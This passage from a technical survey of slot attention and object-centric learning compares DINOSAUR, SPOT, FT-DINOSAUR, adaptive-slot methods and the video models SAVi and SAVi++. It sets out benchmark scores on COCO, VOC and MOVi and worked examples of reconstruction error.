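Slot attention trained on pixels reaches an mBO of 17.2 on COCO. DINOSAUR, which uses pretrained features as its training target, reaches 27.7 or 31.6, depending on its decoder. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2023) introduced DINOSAUR in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, and most later work on real scenes builds on it.

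### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

The features come from DINO, a vision transformer that learned from the ImageNet photographs without their labels. DINO cuts a COCO image into 14 × 14 patches and computes a feature vector for each. Slot attention groups these vectors into slots as usual, and a decoder predicts every patch's feature from the slots. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\|y-h\|^2,$$

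where $h$ holds the DINO features and $y$ the predictions. DINO itself stays fixed, and the masks have one value per patch, so they have to be enlarged to the size of the image.

This is still a squared error, so the earlier argument about colour applies, with features in place of colours. If each slot can store only one vector, giving two regions separate slots reduces the error by $\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\|m_1-m_2\|^2$. Suppose a person in a red shirt and blue trousers, with 20 patches of each, stands beside a dog that covers 40 patches. The shirt and trousers are far apart in colour, but DINO features tend to be similar within an object, so let the squared feature distance be 0.1 between shirt and trousers and 1 between person and dog. Separating shirt from trousers then reduces the error by $10\times0.1=1$, while separating person from dog reduces it by $20\times1=20$, so with two slots,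 the person and the dog get one each.

If a second person of the same size replaces the dog, and the two people's features differ by only 0.1, separating them saves just 2. The same change that keeps the model from splitting one person also leaves little penalty for merging two people, which is the most persistent error of these models.

Pretrained features help mainly as the reconstruction target, judging by experiments in which Seitzer and colleagues varied the encoder and the target separately. Slot attention with a DINO encoder produced striped masks when it had to reconstruct the image, whether they froze the encoder or finetuned it. When the model had to reconstruct DINO features instead, an ordinary convolutional encoder trained from random weights did about as well as a pretrained one.

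The choice of pretraining method matters less. On COCO, targets from four different methods gave mBO between 27.6 and 28.1 and FG-ARI between 37.7 and 40.9. One of them, MAE, learns by filling in missing pixels in partly hidden images, so predicting pixels can produce features useful for finding objects.

Slot attention still adds something that the features lack. In *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025) ran k-means separately on each COCO image's features from DINOv2, DINO's successor. This scored 27.4 FG-ARI and 24.7 mBO, while DINOSAUR with the same kind of features scored 42.5 and 28.8.

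### Is this still unsupervised?

DINOSAUR is unsupervised in the usual sense because it uses no masks or category labels. But it does not learn what an object is from its own training images alone. Seitzer and colleagues compare DINO to a teacher that passes on knowledge from a larger image collection. Even without labels, that collection, ImageNet, contains some human knowledge about objects, because people took the photographs and others selected them to show particular kinds of things.

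"From raw pixels" is accurate at test time, when the model receives only an image, but less so in training, when another network supplies the targets. Didolkar and colleagues trained a transformer encoder from random weights on COCO with DINOv2 targets, and it scored 42.3 on FG-ARI and 27.3 on mBO, close to the model with a pretrained encoder. They report that without pretrained targets, the representations collapse on real images and the model finds no objects.

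They also tried to improve the targets during training by slowly updating them to follow the encoder. Even the slowest updates lowered FG-ARI from 48.5 to 37.8, and faster ones lowered it further. At least in this setup, slots can use the information about objects in the pretrained features but cannot add to it.

### What the decoder changes

Seitzer and colleagues tested two decoders. The MLP decoder works like the spatial broadcast decoder, but predicts patch features instead of colours. The transformer decoder is autoregressive, so it predicts the patches one after another from all the slots and the features of earlier patches. It has no alpha masks, so its masks come from how strongly each patch attends to each slot.

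The table includes a second version of mBO, computed against masks that join all objects of one category, such as all the people in a photograph. "VOC" is Pascal VOC.

| Dataset | Decoder | Feature error | FG-ARI | mBO, objects | mBO, categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | MLP | 0.24 | 66.0 | 35.0 | – |
| MOVi-C | Transformer | 0.14 | 55.7 | 42.4 | – |
| VOC | MLP | 0.33 | 24.6 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
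| VOC | Transformer | 0.17 | 24.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| COCO | MLP | 0.31 | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| COCO | Transformer | 0.16 | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 |

The transformer decoder roughly halves the reconstruction error and draws tighter masks than the MLP decoder, but it is worse at separating objects on MOVi-C and COCO. On photographs its largest gains are in the category score, because it tends to put related objects in one slot. On MOVi-C it splits objects across spare slots. Seitzer and colleagues recommend trying the MLP decoder first on a new dataset because it needs less tuning.

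An autoregressive decoder can also learn to ignore the slots. During training it receives the true features of all earlier patches, and by the lower right of the image it can predict the next patch largely from these. In *SPOT*, Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly each patch's error affects the slots during training, and found that the first row and column had far more influence than later patches. They therefore have the decoder follow one of nine paths through the image at each training step, so that every region sometimes comes early. Eight paths start from an edge and one spirals out from the centre.

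SPOT also trains in two stages. In the first model, the decoder's masks matched objects better than slot attention's masks (an mBO of 32.0 compared with 30.0 on COCO). A second model learns to reproduce the masks from the first model's decoder in its slot attention module while still reconstructing features. This extra target also kept training stable enough to adapt the pretrained encoder, whose adaptation had failed in DINOSAUR.

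Neither kind of decoder produces good images. In *SlotDiffusion*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) observe that decoders which blend separate slots produce blurry objects, and that autoregressive ones ignore the image's two-dimensional layout and accumulate errors from patch to patch. SlotDiffusion instead uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. The method adds noise to a compressed version of the image, and the decoder uses the slots to help predict that noise. Users can edit an image by changing its slots.

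On COCO, SlotDiffusion scores 37.3 on FG-ARI and 31.4 on mBO, so it outlines objects about as well as DINOSAUR with a transformer decoder but separates them less well than DINOSAUR with an MLP decoder. It takes DINO features as input but is trained to reconstruct the compressed image. Image reconstruction can therefore work on photographs with a different decoder and loss from the ones Seitzer and colleagues tried without success.

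In *Slot-RAE*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026) apply diffusion directly to DINO features and use a separate, frozen decoder only to view the result as pixels. They could combine slots from different photographs into one coherent scene, which they say the simpler decoders struggle to do. They also call earlier diffusion methods weakly supervised, because many start from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on captioned images. That label fits SlotDiffusion less well than some of the others, because its parts were trained only on the target dataset, except for the DINO encoder it uses for photographs.

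Better pretrained features do not reliably produce better slots. Chapin and colleagues found that DINOSAUR did worse on COCO with either an MLP or a transformer decoder when DINOv3 replaced DINOv2. They suspect that a simple decoder cannot reproduce such rich features from a few slots. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPOT's mBO on VOC drops from 48.1 with DINO to 43.0 with DINOv2. But the same change slightly helped DINOSAUR on COCO.

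### Transfer to new kinds of scenes

Most studies train and test on the same dataset. Didolkar and colleagues trained on COCO and tested, without further training, on six other datasets: ClevrTex, MOVi-C, MOVi-E, ScanNet, YCB and EntitySeg, a collection of varied photographs with detailed masks. The test sets contain 18,874 images in total. The table gives averages weighted by dataset size.

| Model | FG-ARI | mBO |
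|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 68.4 | 32.7 |
| SlotDiffusion | 65.8 | 41.2 |
| SPOT | 55.4 | 35.9 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 71.2 | 42.9 |
| Segment Anything, smaller version with a fixed number of masks | 55.2 | 45.7 |
| Segment Anything, largest version | 79.5 | 73.2 |

DINOSAUR's slots still captured much of the information about objects in unfamiliar scenes. Linear probes predicted an object's category from these slots about as well as from the slots of models trained on each dataset, and predicted its position about 11% less well.

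Training on photographs transferred well to synthetic scenes, but not the other way round. Even models trained on VOC, which has few objects per image, worked well on crowded datasets such as MOVi-E, so realistic training images seem to matter more than variety or the number of objects. Performance levelled off at about 8,000 training images on COCO and about 16,000 on the other datasets, although up to 240,000 were available. The method therefore needs relatively little training data, but collecting more images is unlikely to fix its errors.

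The same paper introduced FT-DINOSAUR, which adapts the encoder to the task. Earlier attempts to do this collapsed because the encoder being trained also produced the targets, so it could make them trivial to predict. Didolkar and colleagues instead use a frozen copy of DINOv2 to produce the targets and train a separate copy as the encoder, with a low learning rate. The complete recipe changed the scores on COCO as follows.

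| Step | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR with DINO | 40.3 | 27.2 |
| DINOv2 instead of DINO | 42.5 | 28.8 |
| Encoder adapted, training settings improved | 48.5 | 30.7 |
| Each patch decoded from its three most likely slots | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| Short extra training at higher resolution | 46.6 | 35.6 |

Adapting the encoder mainly helped separate objects. Before adaptation, the strongest patterns in the features often marked a category or a part, such as all the heads in a group of people. Afterwards they more often marked whole individuals, and the FG-ARI of k-means on the features alone rose from 27.4 to 34.0. Raising the resolution from 16 × 16 to 37 × 37 patches mainly improved the outlines. Some of the low mBO scores in this field therefore come from a coarse grid rather than a failure to find the object.

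FT-DINOSAUR produced better masks than DINOSAUR, but its slots were not consistently more informative. When the models were trained on COCO, probes identified categories on ClevrTex with 83.4% accuracy from DINOSAUR's slots and 77.8% from FT-DINOSAUR's. Accuracy fell less on MOVi-C and MOVi-E. Positions were easier to predict from FT-DINOSAUR's slots on YCB but harder on ClevrTex.

### COCO and VOC in 2026

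Bock and colleagues observe that most methods use only the last layer of the pretrained network. Their method, MUFASA, runs a separate slot attention module on each of the last four layers, matches slots whose masks overlap, and merges each matched group into one slot. It can be added to existing models. With it, SPOT passed its previous best category score on VOC after 51 epochs instead of 944.

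The next table compares MUFASA and foreground-aware slot attention (FASA), which starts from a two-slot division into foreground and background, with earlier methods.

| Method | COCO FG-ARI | COCO mBO | VOC FG-ARI | VOC mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention on pixels | 21.4 | 17.2 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| DINOSAUR, transformer decoder | 34.1 | 31.6 | 24.8 | 44.0 |
| SPOT | 37.8 | 34.7 | 19.7 | 48.1 |
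| FT-DINOSAUR (trained only on COCO) | 48.8 | 36.3 | 25.9 | 37.8 |
| FASA | 38.7 | 36.5 | 25.6 | 50.2 |
| DINOSAUR with MUFASA | 33.9 | 32.7 | 25.2 | 49.2 |
| SPOT with MUFASA | 35.6 | 34.8 | 20.6 | 51.3 |

The change of target in 2023 brought a much larger gain than any later change. On COCO, the newer methods are no better than FT-DINOSAUR in mBO and well below it in FG-ARI. Progress is clearer on VOC, but VOC images often show one large object, which makes them easier and makes FG-ARI a poor measure. Small differences in the table mean little, because the encoders vary and each MUFASA score is the better result from two sets of masks.

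FASA also relies on more outside guidance than its name suggests. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* trains the slots to match masks from MaskCut, an algorithm that links patches with similar DINO features and repeatedly cuts the weakest links to isolate up to three objects. Without these masks, mBO on COCO falls from 36.5 to 26.8. The method also assumes that the foreground touches fewer than two corners of the image, which depends on how people frame photographs. FASA needs no human-drawn masks, but most of its advantage comes from MaskCut's grouping of the pretrained features rather than from slot attention.

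Separating objects from the background is still a problem. On COCO, the two-slot stage reaches an mBO of only 51.8 on the simple task of dividing foreground from background, compared with 46.9 for DINOSAUR with two slots. The paper also reports that small, isolated objects can disappear into the background and that crowds of similar objects are hard to separate.

Better background segmentation does not necessarily improve the segmentation of foreground objects. *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* changed which patches SmoothSA's decoder fills in, favouring those that the model assigned confidently to a slot but reconstructed poorly. Over three training runs on VOC, whole-image ARI rose by 17.4 points and FG-ARI fell by 4.0. Across six datasets, FG-ARI fell in 14 of 18 paired runs. On ClevrTex every score fell, perhaps because texture had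 already misdirected the model's attention and the method reinforced those mistakes.

Merging objects of the same category is the other common error. Bock and colleagues say that MUFASA still tends to put several people in one slot, and that such models generally have this problem. Consistent with this, SPOT with MUFASA has an mBO on COCO of 45.5 against category masks but only 34.8 against the masks of individual objects.

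Didolkar and colleagues found that FT-DINOSAUR merged some objects, split others, and grouped tiny cars on a bridge with the background. In one photograph, it had enough slots for the scene but merged two people while giving the parts of their motorbike separate slots. The researchers argue that some of these cases are reasonable divisions that the annotators did not choose.

### Do segmentation models make slots unnecessary?

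A model trained on human-annotated masks is an obvious alternative for finding objects in photographs. Rubinstein and colleagues tested HQES (High-Quality Entity Segmentation), which was trained on about 151,000 annotated images from COCO and EntitySeg. It scores 87.2 on FG-ARI and 63.8 on mBO on MOVi-E without training on that dataset, well above FT-DINOSAUR on both.

Their table marks FT-DINOSAUR as fine-tuned on MOVi-E, but Didolkar and colleagues report the same scores for a model trained only on COCO. Neither model in the comparison was trained on MOVi-E. The other rows below, except HQES, also come from Didolkar and colleagues.

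| Model | Trained on MOVi-E? | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | No | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, without the high-resolution stage | Yes | 82.0 | 28.1 |
| Segment Anything, smaller version with a fixed number of masks | No | 38.5 | 27.4 |
| Segment Anything, largest version | No | 84.7 | 69.7 |
| HQES | No | 87.2 | 63.8 |

When trained on MOVi-E, the slot model comes within about five points of HQES at separating objects, but its masks fit no better. The smaller version of Segment Anything does worse than the slot models when limited to a fixed number of masks. Much of the larger version's advantage may therefore come from its size and its ability to output as many masks as a scene needs, which helps with small objects. This explains part of the gap but does not remove it, because outputting a suitable number of masks is part of the task.

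Rubinstein and colleagues then asked what separating objects is good for. Image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, for example by recognising a waterbird from the water. Their test, OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), needs no additional training and works as follows:

1. A model such as HQES or FT-DINOSAUR divides the image into masks.
2. For each mask, the program greys out everything else, crops the image to the masked region and enlarges it.
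3. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, classifies each crop.
4. The program picks the crop most likely to show the main object and uses its label.

The last step is difficult. For the headline results, the crop is chosen using the correct label: it is the one for which CLIP gives that label the highest probability. These results therefore show what perfect selection might achieve. The realistic alternative is to pick the crop that five CLIP models are most certain about on average. The table gives the accuracy of both methods in percent. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this is accuracy on the hardest combination of object and background.

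| Masks | How the crop is chosen | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.6 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Certainty | 83.8 | 95.2 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | Correct label | 92.1 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES | Certainty | 86.8 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| HQES | Correct label | 96.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

Without the correct label, masks still help a great deal on ImageNet-D, whose images place objects in unusual settings, but they help less on Waterbirds and hurt performance on ImageNet-9. HQES's masks are better than FT-DINOSAUR's on three of the four datasets and tie on UrbanCars. Using the correct label to choose the object also makes the task easier for a reason that has little to do with masks: the program succeeds if CLIP names the right class on any one of the crops. Rubinstein and colleagues present this label-based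 version as a diagnostic and identify the choice of object as the main unsolved step.

Published replies to Rubinstein and colleagues' paper are hard to find, but one obvious objection is that HQES learned from people what to outline. MOVi-E contains scanned everyday objects, much like those that COCO's annotators outlined, so its success there does not explain how a system could discover objects without being shown any. Rubinstein and colleagues question whether it is worth requiring systems to learn without such examples. They point out that infants learn from motion and depth as well as still images, and argue that researchers should use all the data they have. That is sensible for building a useful system, but it does not help where nobody has drawn masks or where people do not know what the right units are.

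The other objection is that a mask is only a region of an image. A model needs a description of an object to predict what the object will do or to place it in a new scene. OCCAM does not test the descriptions that slots provide, because it keeps only FT-DINOSAUR's masks and uses CLIP to describe each crop. Didolkar and colleagues regard explicit object representations as a main advantage over Segment Anything, and the recombined scenes in *Slot-RAE* show one use for them. But these representations have weaknesses. On MOVi-E, a linear probe on DINOSAUR's slots predicts object positions with an $R^2$ of only 0.45.

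Such descriptions can also start from a segmentation model's masks, as OCCAM's crops show. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) lists two world models that do this. OC-STORM feeds object features derived from Segment Anything into a transformer that predicts what happens next. Dyn-O, which predicts video from computer games, uses Segment Anything's masks to supervise its slots.

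## What decides whether a slot holds a part, an object or a group?

Most slot models divide every image into the same number of slots, which a user has to choose in advance, whereas Segment Anything can output as many masks as a scene needs. With too many slots for a scene, a model tends to split objects, and with too few, it has to merge them. Texture can also cause splitting, but the wrong number of slots causes errors even when the features are good.

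### One street with 11 slots

Suppose a street scene contains a bus and three pedestrians, and the model has 11 slots. The four objects and the background need five slots, so six are spare. As before, each slot stores one feature vector, so giving two regions separate slots lowers the error by $\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\|m_1-m_2\|^2$. This amount is never negative, so leaving a slot empty never lowers the reconstruction error.

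The bus covers 120 patches, and the squared feature distance between its front and back halves is 0.1. Giving the bus a second slot lowers the error by $30\times0.1=3$. Each pedestrian covers 10 patches, so splitting one into halves that differ by the same amount lowers the error by only 0.25. Spare slots therefore go to large objects before small ones, and some go to the background, which is larger still.

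Now suppose the scene has 19 pedestrians and the bus. These 20 objects require 21 slots, so with only 11, some slots must hold several objects. If any two pedestrians differ by 0.1, each pedestrian who joins another's slot adds 0.5 to the reconstruction error. Splitting the bus reduces it by 3, so the model reconstructs the scene better if it takes a slot from the pedestrians and gives it to the bus. The model can then merge some objects and split others in the same image, as when FT-DINOSAUR merged two people but gave the parts of their motorbike separate slots.

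Experiments confirm that the number of slots matters. In *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum*, Moon, Seong and Heo (2026) varied it in SlotContrast, a video model that reconstructs pretrained features, on MOVi-C videos, which contain 3 to 10 objects. With 7, 11 and 15 slots, FG-ARI was 74.9, 69.3 and 61.8, and mBO was 27.9, 32.7 and 31.2. FG-ARI was highest with 7 slots and mBO with 11, probably because merging small objects lowers FG-ARI only slightly, whereas mBO counts every object equally.

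### Selecting the best slots

An obvious remedy is to start with too many slots and penalise the model for each one it uses. AdaSlot, from 2024, does this, but the penalty works against the reconstruction error, which falls as more slots take part. Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, instead choose the slots by a separate rule. They score each slot by how much of its attention falls on patches that it wins:

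$$Q_j=\frac{\sum_{i\in W_j}a_{ij}}{\sum_i a_{ij}},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight of patch $i$ on slot $j$, and $W_j$ is the set of patches on which slot $j$ has the largest weight. A slot with weights of 0.9 on the 10 patches it wins and 0.05 on 40 others scores $9/11=0.82$. A diffuse slot, with 0.4 on 10 winning patches and 0.2 on 40 others, scores $4/12=0.33$. In training, QASA then works as follows:

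1. Run slot attention with more slots than almost any image needs (33 for COCO), and compute $Q_j$ for each.
2. Go through the slots from the highest score to the lowest, and skip any slot with more than 70% of its attention on patches that the chosen slots already cover.
3. Stop when the chosen slots cover 80% of the patches. On photographs, a patch counts as covered if its weights on the chosen slots add up to at least 0.5.
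4. Reconstruct the features from the chosen slots, with the others almost or completely switched off.

At test time there is no selection. Each patch goes to the slot with the largest weight, and slots that win nothing drop out.

On COCO, QASA reached an mBO of 36.7, compared with 35.0 for SPOT, which uses a fixed number of slots. With 33 slots and no selection, QASA's model scored only 25.5. Selecting slots for coverage alone gave 25.3, adding the quality score raised this to 35.0, and skipping redundant slots raised it to 36.7. Having far more slots than objects also did little harm on MOVi-E, where each scene has 11 to 23 objects. Going from 30 slots to 64 lowered mBO only from 39.1 to 38.7.

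SPOT still did slightly better on both MOVi datasets. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of object counts in synthetic scenes, which suits a well-chosen fixed number of slots. Object counts vary more in everyday photographs, so an adaptive method has more to gain there.

### Removing duplicates and merging slots

*MetaSlot* identifies surplus slots by matching each slot to the nearest of 512 learned object descriptions, called prototypes. If two slots match the same prototype, it keeps the first and drops the second before running slot attention again. Because the prototypes may start far from the objects in the current image, it adds noise to the features in this second run and reduces the noise to zero by the last round.

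With DINOSAUR's MLP decoder on COCO, MetaSlot raised FG-ARI from 38.6 to 40.3 and mBO from 27.7 to 29.5. Without duplicate removal, the scores were 38.2 and 28.5, which eliminated the gain in FG-ARI and part of the gain in mBO. But with a diffusion decoder on ClevrTex, MetaSlot lowered FG-ARI from 82.7 to 77.6. Removing duplicates is also risky in crowded scenes, because many prototypes correspond to categories. For example, one prototype corresponds to umbrellas, and if two umbrellas both matched it, only one slot would remain for them.

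A dropped slot takes its information with it. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, combine slots instead. For two slots with attention weights $p_i$ and $q_i$ on patch $i$, they compute a soft version of IoU:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_iq_i}{\sum_i(p_i+q_i-p_iq_i)}.$$

Merging starts only once the slots have settled. The method then replaces the pair of slots with the highest overlap by a single slot, the average of the two weighted by how much attention each has received, and adds their attention maps. It repeats this until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold set from the distribution of overlaps in training.

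For DINOSAUR on MOVi-C, merging slots only at test time raised mBO from 42.4 to 44.5, and merging them during training raised it to 48.4. Keeping the information in the surplus slots also matters. On VOC, merging raised the category version of mBO from 51.2 to 55.3, but switching the surplus slots off left it at 51.2.

Merging slots by overlap repairs cases where slots compete for the same patches, but not clean splits into parts. If two slots share every patch of a dog equally, their overlap is $0.25/0.75=1/3$, the highest possible value because a patch's weights add up to one. If one slot takes the dog's head and the other its body, with weights near 1, the overlap is close to 0 and the method does not merge them. Merging also cannot add a slot when a scene has more objects than slots.

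Some systems discard slots only after training. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026), a system for visual puzzles, uses attention maps to identify and discard inactive slots, so later stages process only the rest.

### Adding slots where reconstruction is poor

SlotCurri, Moon and colleagues' method, starts training with too few slots and adds more. On MOVi-C it begins with 2, moves to 5 after a tenth of training and to 11 after a quarter. At each step it uses the decoder masks to divide the reconstruction error among the current slots, then allocates new slots in proportion to each one's share. For example, when the count rises from 5 to 11, a slot responsible for half the error gets three of the six new slots. Each new slot is a copy of its parent with random noise added, so it starts near the region that needs more detail. This is meant to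 keep a slot on its object if it already fits that object well, and to move some objects to new slots if one slot covers several.

On YouTube-VIS, Moon and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to a baseline with an FG-ARI of 36.1. Adding random slots in stages raised it to 38.8, and placing them by reconstruction error raised it to 42.6. A loss that preserves local contrast in the features raised it to 43.6, and a second pass backwards through the video raised it to 44.8. Among objects represented by at least one slot, the average number of slots per object fell from 1.38 to 1.26. Most objects still lacked a good mask, since only 30.3% had a slot that overlapped them by at least half, up from 24.9%.

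The next table compares each method's mBO with that of the fixed-slot model it builds on or competes with. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the encoders, decoders and evaluation differ between rows.

| Method | Compared with | Dataset | mBO, fixed slots | mBO, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSlot | DINOSAUR with MLP decoder | COCO | 27.7 | 29.5 |
| QASA | SPOT | COCO | 35.0 | 36.7 |
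| QASA | SPOT | MOVi-E | 40.1 | 39.1 |
| Slot merging | SPOT | MOVi-E | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| SlotCurri | SlotContrast | MOVi-C | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| SlotCurri | SlotContrast | MOVi-E | 29.2 | 28.9 |

FG-ARI is often more flattering. SlotCurri raised it by 8.3 points on MOVi-C while mBO barely changed, which suggests that grouping improved but outlines did not. Moon and colleagues consider FG-ARI the more direct measure of splitting. Chatzisavvas and colleagues leave it out of their comparisons because it tends to favour merged objects, and they note that merging raised it from 32.2 to 64.1 on MOVi-E. Whether splitting or merging lowers FG-ARI more depends on the sizes of the objects, so a large gain in that score alone is weak evidence that a model has found the right number of objects.

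### How many feature cells does a small object cover?

SlotCurri helped least on MOVi-E, where small objects stayed entangled. Moon and colleagues blame the coarse 24 × 24 feature map and the lack of any signal that separates similar, overlapping objects.

The grid comes from cutting a 336 × 336 frame into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. An upright rectangular object $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high has the area of $wh/14^2$ cells, but it rarely lines up with the grid. Averaged over all positions, it touches $(w/14+1)(h/14+1)$ cells and, if both sides are at least 14 pixels long, completely fills $(w/14-1)(h/14-1)$ of them.

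| Side of a square object | Area in cells | Cells touched, on average | Cells filled, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 pixels | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 28 pixels | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 56 pixels | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| 112 pixels | 64 | 81 | 49 |

For a 28-pixel object, eight of the nine cells also contain something else. A vision transformer computes each feature from the whole image, so a mixed cell's feature can still carry information about the object, but a mask made of whole cells cannot follow the object's outline. In the worst position, the object's edges run through the middle of cells, and the best whole-cell mask any model could produce consists of the one full cell and the four half-full cells beside it. This mask covers 588 of the object's 784 pixels and 392 pixels of its surroundings, so its IoU is $588/(784+392)=0.5$.

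A finer grid would help. An object that fills 1% of an image has the area of about 2 cells on DINOSAUR's 14 × 14 grid, 6 on SlotCurri's and 14 on the 37 × 37 grid that FT-DINOSAUR uses in its last stage. But a finer grid would not separate two identical overlapping boxes if their features are nearly the same.

The explanation also leaves out the number of slots. On MOVi-E, SlotCurri ends with 15 slots, but a scene can contain 23 objects plus a background. When most of the objects are visible, some slots must hold several of them, no matter how fine the grid is. SlotCurri's rule for placing new slots may add to the problem, because a small object contributes little to the total error. Dividing each slot's error by its area would remove that bias, but on YouTube-VIS this lowered FG-ARI from 44.8 to 40.4, and the slots often separated people's heads from their bodies.

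### A wheel, a car or a traffic jam

Even if a model always had the right number of slots for the annotators' masks, those masks might not mark the right units. A mechanic may need a wheel, a driver a car and a traffic planner the whole traffic jam. A benchmark counts only one of these levels as correct, the one its annotators marked.

Scores penalise reasonable divisions that differ from the annotations. *HSA* (Madan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that separated a skier's poles from the skier and a plate from the food around it. The annotations kept each pair together, so ARI counted both divisions as mistakes.

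Hierarchical Slot Attention (HSA) divides each image at three levels of detail at once. On COCO it uses 2 slots for foreground and background, 6 for categories and 11 for individual objects, and each set has its own slot attention module and decoder. Training adds human masks for 10% of the images and an alignment loss that encourages finer slots to resemble coarser ones. The table gives whole-image ARI with and without these two additions.

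| Training | Foreground and background | Categories | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 46.3 | 39.0 | 35.2 |
| With alignment | 47.1 | 39.5 | 35.6 |
| With human masks | 66.9 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| With both | 67.0 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

The masks account for almost all of the improvement. Madan and colleagues argue that a hierarchy of this kind cannot emerge without supervision, because category names are human constructs. That is plausible for names, but the experiment does not prove it for grouping in general. The scores measure agreement with human annotations, so training on such annotations should raise them. HSA's finest level is the whole individual, with no level for parts such as wheels, and HSA does not force a fine slot to lie inside a coarse one. On average, 86.4% of the attention of a slot for an individual fell within its best-matching category slot, almost the same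 as the 86.3% for SPOT models trained separately for each level.

Another approach lets a user say what a slot should hold. *CTRL-O* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2025) turns a phrase into a vector and adds it to one of the starting slots, while the slots without a phrase describe the rest of the image. With this step alone, prompted slots bound to the right object only 8.1% of the time on COCO, because the model could reconstruct the image just as well while ignoring the phrase.

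The remedy was a contrastive loss, which makes the features a slot attends to resemble its own phrase more than the other phrases in the training batch. The loss uses these features because the slot itself already contains the phrase and could satisfy the loss without attending to the right region. With this loss, and with the phrase also given to the decoder, the success rate rose to 61.3%, compared with 71.2% for a version trained directly on the true masks. Each COCO prompt included the coordinates of the object's centre as well as its category, which made the tests easier. The tests also used COCO's object categories, so they do not show how reliably a user could switch from a car to its wheel.

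Prompting fits the view of Greff and colleagues that the right level of grouping depends on the task. Their example is a stack of chairs. Someone moving it to another room should treat the stack as one object, someone counting chairs needs each chair separately, and someone repairing a chair may need its parts. They still consider some groupings better than others. The parts of an object should help predict one another, and the object should be largely independent of its surroundings. If a branch hides part of a balloon, the hidden part can be predicted from the visible part, but if the whole balloon is hidden, its presence can't be predicted from the forest around it. A balloon is therefore a better unit than a balloon joined to a patch of forest.

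This test excludes many groupings but still allows units of several sizes, and these do not always form one hierarchy. A page of text divides into lines or into sentences, and a sentence can start in the middle of one line and end in the middle of the next. A page also contains more than 3,000 letters, so representing every unit at once would be wasteful. Greff and colleagues propose that a system should settle on one division at a time and switch when the task changes, guided by memory or by its performance on the task. Slot attention trained only to reconstruct images has no such guidance. Video adds some evidence about which units to use that a single image lacks, because parts of one object usually move together.

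## Do slots keep hold of objects that move, hide or change shape?

Slot attention has no means of keeping a slot on the same object throughout a video when it processes each frame separately. On CATER, a set of rendered videos of moving shapes, it scored only 7.3% on video FG-ARI. Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, reached 92.8% with SAVi (Slot Attention for Video), which carries the slots forward in a loop of two steps:

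1. **Correct:** slot attention updates the slots from the features of the current frame.
2. **Predict:** a small transformer lets the slots exchange information and outputs the starting slots for the next frame.

SAVi carries its slots over from one frame to the next, so a slot that held a red ball starts the next frame close to the ball's features and tends to be assigned the same patches again. Kipf and colleagues trained SAVi on clips of six frames, but its segmentation stayed about as good over 24 frames. Most later video models still carry slots over in some form but change the training signal.

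### What flow, depth and hints contribute

The shared motion of an object's parts is a grouping cue called common fate. Reconstructing each frame does not use this cue, because a model can redraw a frame without any information about how it differs from the last one. SAVi can instead predict optical flow, which is the distance and direction that each pixel's content moves between frames.

The earlier formula for squared error shows why this helps. In the example of the red ball and the half-red, half-blue ball, the grouping with the lowest error was wrong when the target was colour. If the balls have 100 pixels each and slide in opposite directions at 2 pixels per frame, their flow is $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, so giving each ball its own slot lowers the error by $50\times16=800$. Separating the red and blue halves of the second ball doesn't lower the error, because both halves move in the same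 way.

A ball at rest and the wall behind it both have zero flow, so flow can't distinguish them. A moving camera creates a different problem by adding motion to the entire image. *SAVi++* (Elsayed, Mahendran and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems by adding depth as a training target, expressed as $\log(1+d)$ for a pixel at distance $d$. If the resting ball is 4 metres away and the wall 9 metres, their targets are 1.61 and 2.30, which differ even though neither object moves. In driving videos, a laser scanner supplies depth for only a few scattered pixels, and training ignores the others. This sparse depth was enough for SAVi++ to separate and track objects on real roads, although a larger encoder and randomly cropped training frames also helped it scale.

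SAVi can also start each slot from a hint about one object in the first frame. Kipf and colleagues tested this on MOVi++, which resembles MOVi-C. FG-ARI was 77.4% with bounding boxes as hints and 78.3% with only the centre point of each box. Misplacing the points by up to 20% of the average object's size did little harm. Removing the hints caused a large drop, and without flow SAVi found no meaningful objects even when it had hints. Flow estimated by another unsupervised model worked almost as well as the simulator's true flow. K-means on flow and pixel position scored only 32.6% with the same centre points, so SAVi was doing more than clustering the flow.

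Hints can determine whether a slot holds a part or a whole. In MOVi++, a pair of green fists is annotated as a single object. SAVi tracked both fists in one slot when given one box around them, and in separate slots when given a box for each. But someone has to supply the boxes, so this is a form of supervision.

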